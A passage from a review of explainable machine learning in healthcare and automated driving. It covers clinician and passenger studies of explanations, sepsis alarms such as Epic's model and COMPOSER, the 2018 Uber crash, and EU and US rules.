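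Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features that seemed to worsen several scores. The planner's overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, which is also higher than the 0.524 of the original planner without an autoencoder. The car stayed on the road more often and collided less, but it also made less progress. They do not report what happens when they switch off three other features of similar strength, so some of the gain might come from making the planner more cautious in general.

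Their clearest result about inputs came from another planner, iPAD, and didn't require interpreting features. Removing the rear camera left the feature activations unchanged, and the gradient from the output to that camera was zero, so an attribution map that assigned any importance to the rear camera would be wrong.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, measured how much each input affected the features of a planner with a single front camera. They combined 9,000 images with three route instructions and two driving histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, the route instruction for 26.1% and the history for 24.0%, with the rest due to interactions between inputs. These shares depend on how different the chosen histories were, and some of the combinations are unrealistic, such as a history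 of approaching fast paired with an image taken while waiting at a light.

Gagvani and colleagues also edited images, for example by turning a green light red, and recorded which features responded. They then amplified those features directly and measured the change in braking. The direction matched in 61% of cases, but the correlation between the two effects was only 0.17. Naming a feature "red light" because it responds to red lights therefore gives little information about how strongly it makes the planner brake.

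### Warnings while the car is moving

The attributions in Makansi et al., Jost et al. and Lu et al. all require the target's true future, so they can't provide a warning before an error occurs. Engineers can use them to audit recorded drives, for instance to check whether harmful neighbours become more common in a new city.

A moving car could instead measure what its forecast depends on by removing each neighbour from the input in turn and rerunning the predictor. It could measure the change as Roelofs and colleagues do, by dividing the ground into half-metre squares and comparing the squares that the predicted tracks cover before and after a removal. If each set of tracks covers 100 squares and they share 60, the overlap is 60 of the 140 squares covered by either set, or 0.43. The measure ignores the tracks' probabilities and the speeds along them, so it could miss a change from braking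 early to braking late on the same path.

A low overlap shows that the forecast depends on a neighbour, which is appropriate if the neighbour is the car directly ahead. To detect a harmful dependence, the software would also need information on which road users should affect the forecast. Roelofs and colleagues relied on five people per scene to identify those road users, and each person could view the whole 20 seconds.

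## Studies of clinicians and road users shown explanations

Someone has to judge whether a model should depend on the inputs that an explainer identifies. In a hospital this is usually a doctor or nurse, and in an automated car it may be a passenger. Researchers have asked such people what they need from explanations, how much they trust a model and how well they think they understand it. Fewer experiments have recorded what people decide. Self-reports and decisions can differ, because a nurse may understand an attribution map, like it and trust the model more because of it, yet still act on a wrong prediction.

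### What clinicians ask for

In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), some of whom later developed the FIT explainer, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. Six worked in intensive care and four in the emergency department. The intensive-care staff imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency staff imagined a patient who looked well but had a high risk score.

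The clinicians wanted to know which variables had led to the prediction, so they could compare it with their own judgement and justify their decisions to colleagues and patients. They also wanted to know how certain the model was. In intensive care, they asked which change in the patient's state had led to the prediction, which is close to what Delta-XAI computes. Examples of similar patients did not appeal to staff who might have only minutes to act.

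The clinicians also wanted to know when the model might perform poorly, for example because it lacked part of a patient's history. They would accept an inaccurate model if they understood why it was inaccurate. An attribution map divides credit among the inputs the model has, so it can't show that part of a patient's history is missing. It also doesn't indicate when a patient is unlike those in the training data.

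Tonekaboni and colleagues add that explanations should be consistent, reflecting clinical differences between patients rather than details of how developers built the model. Consistency can conflict with faithfulness, since a faithful explanation may have to change when a hospital retrains its network.

In these interviews, clinicians described what they wanted from an imagined tool. Most of the ten already knew something about machine learning, so other staff might ask for different things.

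### Three kinds of explanation for one model

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed explanations of a real network to 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centres. The network, an LSTM trained on 284,302 hospital admissions, predicts whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. They used integrated gradients for attribution, CoMTE for counterfactuals and Anchors for rules.

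Each participant looked at five patients. They first ranked the five variables that they thought best indicated high risk. They then saw the three explanations in random order and could revise their ranking after each. They also rated statements about trust and understanding from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The averages were:

| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
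|---|---|---|---|
| "Increased my trust in the predictions" (−2 to 2) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "Increased my understanding of the model" (−2 to 2) | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" (−2 to 2) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking after each explanation | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution did best on every measure, but its lead was small. After adjustment for factors such as the case and the order of the explanations, it scored 0.17 points higher on trust than counterfactuals and 0.21 higher than rules. When Brown and colleagues asked at the end about each type of explanation in general, attribution still had the highest average trust score, but the differences were no longer statistically significant.

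The attribution explanations may have led people to change more rankings partly because they listed more variables, which gave people more reasons to make a change. They showed the five highest-scoring variables plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, for an average of 5.6. The counterfactuals averaged 3.8 variables, and the rules averaged 3.8 conditions.

The ratings of understanding are also self-reported, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports do not always match objective measures. They did not test understanding directly, for example by asking participants to predict how the model's risk score would change if the patient needed less oxygen.

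The study also can't show whether the added trust was deserved. The researchers chose five records from the riskiest 5% of the training data and altered some readings to raise the risk further. An expert clinician confirmed that the results looked realistic and high-risk, so participants never saw a false alarm. The researchers checked that the explanations looked reasonable but did not test whether they were faithful.

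The participants' preferences are useful for designing a display. Eighteen of the 39 (46%) wanted to see several kinds of explanation together, and 77% preferred a short list of the most important variables to a complete one. Physicians considered explanations more important after the exercise than before, while nurses' opinions did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that an explanation is less likely to affect what nurses do next because they follow more fixed protocols.

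Cardiovascular staff had similar preferences in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026). They wanted a bar chart of Shapley values by default, with counterfactuals available on request for doubtful or high-stakes predictions. They found rules from Anchors clear but feared that a rule with only two conditions would oversimplify the case.

### When explainers disagree

Many deployed models could have several explainers, which often give different answers. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care how they would react to such differences. They showed the clinicians a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's early warning score will trigger an alert.

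The participants saw two patients, each with explanations from two methods that each listed three main factors. For one patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alert, while the other method did not list that sign. For the other patient, both methods listed it but ranked it differently.

The clinicians did not mind the disagreement much, as long as the alert was right. They treated the tool as a prompt to examine the patient, and some pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. This makes sense when clinicians respond to every alert by visiting the bedside. But the model's prediction was correct in both scenarios, so the interviews can't show what happens when a persuasive explanation accompanies a false alarm.

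They also can't show which explanation was faithful. An explanation seems plausible if it names the vital sign that eventually triggered the alert, but a model that predicts hours ahead may have relied on something else. One senior doctor preferred a method because it "fits with my ground truth". Twelve of the 14 said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking.

Ten participants wanted explanations to show physiological trends instead of routine facts such as length of stay, which they already knew to be a risk factor. If a model depends heavily on length of stay, leaving it out would make the explanation more useful at the bedside but less faithful, and would hide a dependence that might fail in a hospital with different discharge practices. A developer could show trends to ward staff and keep the complete attribution map for auditing.

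Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less once staff have seen it make good predictions. But after a distribution shift, such as a change of equipment or treatment, a model's good record with earlier patients is weaker evidence of its accuracy, and by then experienced users may have stopped reading the explanations.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

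Trusting a model more does not always lead to better decisions. Suppose a nurse acts on 70% of a model's alerts, whether they are correct or wrong, and explanations raise this to 80%. If 90 of every 100 alerts are correct, the nurse now acts on nine more correct alerts and one more wrong one. If only 60 are correct after a distribution shift, the nurse acts on six more correct alerts and four more wrong ones. A helpful explanation should make people more likely to follow correct predictions and less likely to follow wrong ones, so an experiment has to include both kinds of prediction.

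*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a large experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in 2023. In the experiment, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half, chosen at random, saw an AI model's predictions with heatmaps of the chest X-ray, and the rest saw the predictions alone.

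Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also trained deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. According to Healthcare Dive, heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

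For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Such a heatmap looks wrong to a radiologist but may accurately show that the model is using age. The heatmaps should have made clinicians suspicious, yet most of the harm from the biased models remained. According to Jabbour, this is because clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means before it can help them. In this example, they would have had to infer from a highlighted bone that the model was responding to the patient's age.

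An attribution map for a hospital table might work better because it would list "age" by name. TimeSHAP's high scores for age led to an audit of a fraud model, but the people who acted on them were reviewing averages over many cases. A clinician with one patient can't easily tell whether age has too much influence on the prediction, especially when age does affect the risk.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw attribution maps. The increase from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

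*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) reports that ten clinicians followed a model's advice on hospital admission 86% of the time on average, and concludes that they relied on it too much, even when it was wrong. More experienced clinicians followed it more often. The cases the model got wrong also seemed harder for the clinicians, so they might have made some of the same mistakes without it.

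*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study in which explanations improved a combined measure of accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. This measure can improve just because people accept more correct recommendations, so researchers should report the two parts separately. The review also finds that over-reliance was particularly likely when people found explanations very reassuring or had little time.

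### Doses in intensive care

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how advice changed the treatment that 86 intensive-care doctors chose for patients with sepsis. The doctors chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. For each patient, a doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, a dose recommended by a system called the AI Clinician, or that recommendation with an explanation.

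The system's advice changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres per hour without an explanation and 85 with one. It changed the vasopressor dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. Explanations therefore did not make the advice more influential. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were also no more likely to follow the explained advice, which is a reason to be cautious about the ratings Brown and colleagues collected.

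However, the result is only weak evidence about better explanations. The AI Clinician, which is not a deep network, assigns each patient to one of 750 groups and recommends the doses it learned for that group. The explanation listed the five variables on which the patient was closest to the group's average. This showed why the patient belonged to the group, but not which readings had determined the dose. Some doctors also said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible.

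The experiment also measured influence rather than the quality of decisions, because nobody knows the best dose for a given patient with sepsis. To study mistakes, the team invented some obviously unsafe recommendations in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 38 doctors each treated six simulated patients in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme under- or overdoses.

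Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would therefore have gone ahead, though the 83% rises to 92% if it includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion. Unsafe recommendations were relatively easy to catch because the doses were extreme, doctors chose their own doses before seeing the advice, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unsafe doses could exaggerate how often doctors would intervene.

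The display also showed four kinds of explanation, including the most important variables and the predicted effect of the dose on mortality. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tracked the gaze of 19 of the doctors. They fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommended dose. The average for each explanation rose only from 75 to 94, and the study was too small to tell whether that rise was real.

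The doctors probably recognised unsafe advice mainly by comparing it with their own doses. But every doctor saw the explanations, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have caught without explanations. The system and its explanations were also fictional. The doctors' ratings of each explanation's usefulness were again a poor guide to behaviour, since they did not correlate with how often the doctors looked at it.

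### Explanations corrected by doctors

A more recent study used a deep network that recommends insulin doses from hospital records. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, fitted explanations to the network with a regression similar to KernelSHAP's, but added penalties for disagreeing with medical knowledge. In simplified form, the method minimises

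$$\sum_m w_m\big(\langle\alpha,x_m\rangle - y_m\big)^2 + \sum_k \lambda_k\,C_k(\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ contains the scores for single variables and pairs of variables, $x_m$ marks the inputs kept in an altered copy of the patient's record, and $y_m$ is the network's output for that copy. The weights $w_m$ are the same as in KernelSHAP. Each $C_k$ penalises explanations that break a medical rule, and $\lambda_k$ sets the size of the penalty. Three experts reviewed the variables and the direction and size of their effects, and the developers revised the rules until the experts were satisfied.

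The first term rewards faithfulness and the second rewards plausibility. The penalties may mostly remove noise if the network has learned sensible relationships, but they can hide the error if it hasn't. For the glucose forecaster that had learned the wrong effect of insulin, an explanation forced to agree with physiology could have shown the expected effect and made the fault harder to find.

In a test with eight clinicians, junior doctors chose insulin doses more accurately with the explained system, while senior doctors' accuracy changed little, though both groups became more confident. He and colleagues also scored explanations by how well they matched the experts' choice of important variables, which measures plausibility. A deletion test on the network before and after adding the medical rules would show how much the rules reduced the faithfulness of its explanations.

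### Passengers who hear a wrong explanation

Few clinicians can tell from looking at a patient whether a network relied on lactate, but a car's passengers can check its explanation against the street outside. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) used passengers' ability to check explanations to study the effect of explanation errors. They showed 232 people short videos of simulated drives in which the car announced what it was doing and why.

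Each participant saw nine scenes in three versions. In one scene, the car slowed for a pedestrian. The correct announcement was that the car was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. A second version gave the right action but the wrong reason, a cyclist. The third gave the wrong action as well, announcing that the car was merging right because of a cyclist. The driving was identical and lawful in all three versions.

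| Rating | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People rated the driving as worse when only the explanation had changed, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues. The passengers' reaction may be sensible, because a car that misidentifies a pedestrian as a cyclist may predict the wrong speed or path for that person next time, even if it braked correctly this time. Confidence fell further when the announced action would have caused a crash.

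The size of the effect may not carry over to real journeys. People saw the same scene three times with different announcements, which made the errors easy to notice. They watched on a screen, and their average age was 23.6. The researchers wrote the announcements, so the study doesn't show how often a real explainer would make such mistakes.

The study also did not test explanations that fit the scene on the street but misstate why the model acted. Suppose a car brakes because its predictor reacts to an irrelevant parked van while a pedestrian happens to be crossing. An announcement that the car braked for the pedestrian would satisfy the passengers but would be unfaithful. Passengers can catch implausible explanations, but to catch this one, someone would have to remove the van from the input and run the predictor again.

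### Documented and assumed needs

According to the interviews, clinicians need short explanations that fit into their work, show changes over time and state how certain the prediction is. They also need evidence that the model is accurate. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025) reports that 23 clinicians in England valued explanations of ECG software but did not consider them essential if the software was accurate.

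Tests under distribution shift would address some of what clinicians want better than explanations would. Based on interviews with physicians, *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (2026) recommends testing ECG models with different devices, poor signals, misplaced electrodes and clinically important groups of patients. An attribution map for a single ECG can't replace such tests, though it could help explain a failure they reveal.

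Clinicians who want to know which variables led to an alert need a faithful explanation. But the experiments described here did not compare decisions made with faithful and unfaithful explanations of the same clinical network, so how much harm an unfaithful explanation does in clinical practice is still unknown. Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026), in *From signal to bedside*, point to a similar gap for ECGs. They discuss an evaluation of 12 attribution methods on more than 1.5 million maps, which found limited reliability, and argue that such technical tests need to be accompanied by evidence about clinical use.

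It is still mostly an assumption that explanations help clinicians notice a model's mistakes. Jabbour's experiment found no clear benefit, and the simulated-ward study had no comparison group without explanations.

These studies questioned clinicians and passengers, so the needs of safety engineers are also largely assumed. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) includes debugging among the uses of explanations. It suggests comparing the most important variables in correct predictions, false alarms and missed cases, but warns that the same variables may dominate in all three. An engineer can make this comparison over thousands of patients and rerun the model with a simulated sensor fault, but a nurse responding to an alarm can do neither. A display that suits the nurse may therefore leave out what the engineer needs.

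## Deployed systems, incidents and legal requirements

Hundreds of hospitals use sepsis alarms to monitor patients, and companies test automated cars on public streets. When one of these systems fails, investigators can check whether an explanation would have revealed the fault earlier.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis alarm in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported. According to a review by Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the alarm caught 33% of sepsis cases and did not go off in 83% of stays without sepsis. In 1,000 stays, it would therefore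 catch about 23 of 70 cases and raise about 158 false alarms.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The model is therefore not a deep network. Anyone with the weights could have calculated exactly how much each input contributed to an alert, but the model was proprietary.

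Such an explanation might have been useful. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so they would learn little from an alert that listed antibiotics as its top reason. An engineer who saw that reason could have questioned the design before the model reached any ward. But the explanation would not have shown that the model missed two thirds of cases, because finding that required outcome data.

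The sepsis model also faced an abrupt distribution shift. EHRIntelligence reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, following reports from nurses. COVID-19, like sepsis, can cause fever and rapid breathing. An explanation that listed those signs would have been faithful and plausible even if the alert was useless.

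Epic replaced the regression in 2022 with gradient-boosted trees, which each hospital can fit to its own records. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had fitted it locally:

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Correct alerts at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
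| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

With these thresholds, a patient with a score of 30 would set off an alert at the hospitals in Michigan and Oregon but not at the other two. An attribution map could explain how the model reached 30, but a doctor who had changed hospitals might not learn from it that the alert threshold was different.

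The new version did better than the old one at all four health systems. Epic changed the model type, addressed earlier design problems and added local fitting, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### How COMPOSER declines to predict

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a deep network developed at the University of California San Diego to predict sepsis. COMPOSER gives no risk score for patients who are too unlike those in its training data.

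The network first reduces the influence of old measurements. It multiplies each reading by

$$w(\delta) = 2\left(1-\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha^2\delta/24)}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the number of hours since staff took the measurement and $\alpha$ is a learned constant for that variable. A new reading has a weight of 1. If $\alpha$ is 1, a reading from a day ago has a weight of 0.54. All readings are on a scale where the average is 0, so an old abnormal value gradually moves towards normal. The developers wanted the network to take account of a reading's age without learning that staff test sicker patients more often, since testing habits differ between hospitals.

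An encoder then compresses the record into 40 numbers. COMPOSER compares these with two stored sets of training examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. It calculates how unusual the new patient is, $\eta_{\text{new}}$, from the cosine similarity to the examples in a set. It also calculates how unusual each of the $M$ stored examples is, $\eta_i$, and then computes

$$p = \frac{\#\{i:\eta_i\ge\eta_{\text{new}}\}}{M}$$

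If a set has 1,000 examples and 30 are at least as unusual as the patient, $p$ is 0.03. When $p$ is 0.05 or lower for both sets, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate". This method is called conformal prediction.

COMPOSER made over six million hourly predictions and labelled roughly 20% of those for patients without sepsis as indeterminate, and 8% of those for patients with it. In intensive care at Emory, whose data the developers had not used for training, it raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. But the reported share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop in false alarms.

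If COMPOSER gives scores only to patients who resemble the training data, earlier tests of its explanations are more likely to apply to those patients. But the check for resemblance can miss some shifts. Cosine similarity does not depend on the overall size of the 40 numbers, so doubling all of them would not make a patient look more unusual. The encoder might also discard the difference that a new sensor introduces. In a pure concept shift, patients look the same as before, so COMPOSER would continue to give scores.

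Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest that some indeterminate cases could prompt extra laboratory tests, and that a rise in the weekly rate of such cases could prompt developers to adapt the model. That rate would be simpler to monitor than changes in attribution maps, and monitoring it doesn't require outcome data.

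COMPOSER also shows staff the main factors behind each alert. In the developers' tests, these included temperature, white blood cell count and heart rate. Those factors are plausible for sepsis, but they may not be the ones the model relied on.

### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego. They compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the two years before its introduction with 1,152 from the five months after. Hospital mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after.

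The researchers estimate a larger benefit than these figures show. Their statistical model, which accounted for trends, seasons and patient mix, predicted that mortality would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER. The estimated reduction was therefore 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 fewer deaths. More than half of this reduction comes from the rise in mortality that the model predicted rather than the observed fall. The reduction was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

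Boussina and colleagues did not randomise patients or include a comparison department that was not using COMPOSER during the same months. Nurses also received training on sepsis alerts, which could have improved care by itself. The study did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. It also can't show whether explanations helped, because every alert listed the model's main reasons. A trial could test this by removing the reasons from a random half of the alerts.

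The team monitors COMPOSER for distribution shift with a dashboard that tracks the median of every input. They also check COMPOSER's accuracy every two weeks. Because the dashboard tracks each input separately, it could miss a broken correlation between two sensors.

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) adds a language model to COMPOSER. The model reads clinical notes when COMPOSER's score is close to the alert threshold, and the system then raises an alert only if the model finds a suspicion of bacterial infection. In a test on 754 emergency visits, the share of correct alerts rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, while the share of sepsis cases caught stayed at 70.8%. Because the model relies on the notes, some of this improvement may come from what doctors had already written in them. The test measured the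 alerts' accuracy, not their effect on mortality.

### How staff respond to sepsis alerts

The main early study of staff responses is Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019), *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*. It surveyed staff at a Philadelphia hospital within six hours of 362 alerts and received answers from 180 nurses and 107 providers, the group responsible for treatment decisions:

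| Response | Nurses | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the patient had sepsis at the time of the alert | 13% | 40% |
| Found something new after the alert | 24% | 13% |
| Said the alert changed the patient's care | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

Providers were more likely than nurses to think the patient already had sepsis, which may be why they learned less from the alerts. Only 50% of the nurses and 30% of the providers responded, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented.

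Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues adapted this survey for COMPOSER in *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm* (2024). Of 114 respondents, 38% found the alert useful, 39% were neutral and 23% did not find it useful. Among physicians with up to five years' experience, 14% said the alert had changed what they did, compared with none of those with more experience. COMPOSER's alerts list the main factors, but the hospital, model and wards also differed from those in Philadelphia, so these results don't show that explanations improved the response.

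In San Diego, nurses answered more than half of COMPOSER's alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. Patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses gave that answer than when they answered "no infection suspected". This is weak evidence that the alert speeds up treatment, because nurses presumably chose their answer based on how ill the patient seemed.

Staff complaints about another sepsis alert mostly concern accuracy and timing, which better explanations would not fix. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026), 67 trainee doctors found their hospital's alert or its advice tool unhelpful. About three quarters of them said that the tools often flagged patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and 69% said that patients with sepsis already had the right orders in place.

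### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's official investigation is published as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Smart Cities Dive reports that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her and could not predict her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

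*Blind Spot*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the software reset its tracking each time the classification changed. Suppose a pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second. From one second of positions, a predictor can calculate her speed and forecast that she will move 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane, in the next 2.5 seconds. If a new label erases those positions, the predictor has only her current one, and she appears to be standing still. The software treated Herzberg as stationary even when she was partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her.

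An attribution map of the path predictor alone would probably not have exposed the fault, because the software had deleted the earlier positions before the predictor ran. The map could have shown with perfect faithfulness that the forecast depended on her current position and label. An engineer would still have had to notice that the history was missing, much as a clinician would have to notice the missing vancomycin code in the kidney-injury model.

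A map of the whole system, starting from the raw detections, would have been more useful. It would have scored the earlier detections at zero, which should look wrong to anyone who knows that a pedestrian's past movement helps predict her path. But someone would have had to examine such a map before the crash, for a scene in which the label changed.

Engineers could have tested for the fault more easily without an explainer, by taking recordings of people crossing roads, changing the label halfway through and rerunning the software. If the forecast switched from "crossing" to "stationary", they would have found the fault. This counterfactual test covers the whole system, so it works even when the fault is in a hand-written rule rather than a neural network.

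The crash had other causes that no explanation of the predictor would have addressed. Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically. Fortune (2019) reports that the safety driver was watching a video and that Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the right kind of check, but it covers only one scene, which the developers already knew about.

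### Should explanations be compulsory?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued against requiring explanations in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They point out that a heatmap can show which part of an image mattered without showing what the model found there, and that people tend to assume it found what they would have looked for. Explanations of individual predictions can also be wrong, and doctors have no reliable way to tell which. Medicine already uses drugs whose mechanisms are poorly understood, because trials have shown they work. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want rigorous validation in several settings, and see explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors.

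Validation of the Epic model supports their case because it showed how many patients the model missed. Jabbour's experiment also supports it, since heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from biased models. But a validation study covers only the patients and treatments of its own time. Michigan had to pause the Epic alerts within weeks of its first COVID-19 admission, long before anyone could have completed a new study.

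*Why We Do Need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà et al., 2025) accepts that current explanation methods have real weaknesses, but argues that clinical validation alone can't prevent people from losing control of the systems they use, and that explanations are the main tool against this. The argument is strongest for faults that someone can recognise from the inputs, such as a glucose forecaster that has learned the wrong effect of insulin. It also depends on explanations staying faithful when the data change, which researchers have rarely tested on hospital models.

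In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argues that developers should use models people can read directly, rather than explaining a black box or merely validating it. She argues that a separate explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because otherwise people could use the explanation and discard the model. She also argues that simple models are often just as accurate when the inputs are meaningful variables in a table.

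Her first argument applies most clearly to surrogate models, since an attribution map isn't meant to reproduce the model. Whether her second argument holds depends on the task. In San Diego, COMPOSER had an AUC of 0.953 in intensive care, compared with 0.889 for Epic's commercial model. But COMPOSER had been trained on that hospital's patients, so the gap doesn't show that sepsis prediction needs a deep network. A fair test would compare COMPOSER with an interpretable model trained on the same records.

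A readable model still needs validation. Epic's original regression was simple enough for its developers to inspect every weight, but it still performed badly in other hospitals. Rudin's proposal would remove doubt about whether the explanation is faithful, but not about whether the model is accurate. Evidence of accuracy on local patients therefore matters more than any explanation when a hospital decides whether to deploy a model. Explanations are more useful for finding out why a model is inaccurate.

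### European Union rules

*Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) bases its international comparison of medical AI rules on two documents, the European Union's AI Act and draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent conformity assessment. Article 13 requires developers to make such systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, known risks and any features that help explain the output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override it and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness.

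Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is different from an attribution map of the model. The right applies only to a list of high-risk uses that includes emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general, so many hospital alarms would not be covered.

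Under the EU AI Act as adopted, the duties for high-risk systems apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the duties do not yet bind device makers in December 2026. The Act mostly leaves requirements for cars to separate vehicle-approval law.

### United States and United Nations rules

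US law exempts some decision-support software from medical-device rules. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA's 2022 guidance treats an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a device, partly because staff have little time to review the basis for it. The agency revised this guidance in January 2026. The review requirement gives developers a legal reason to display the factors behind a recommendation, but if the displayed factors don't reflect how the model produced it, clinicians would be reviewing a false basis.

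The FDA also lets developers get planned changes to a device approved in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the developer describes the changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Boussina and colleagues set up such a plan, which triggers retraining if COMPOSER's performance falls below set limits. Under a plan based only on performance, a retrained network that was just as accurate but relied on different inputs could be approved. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers a device's whole life, including monitoring after release.

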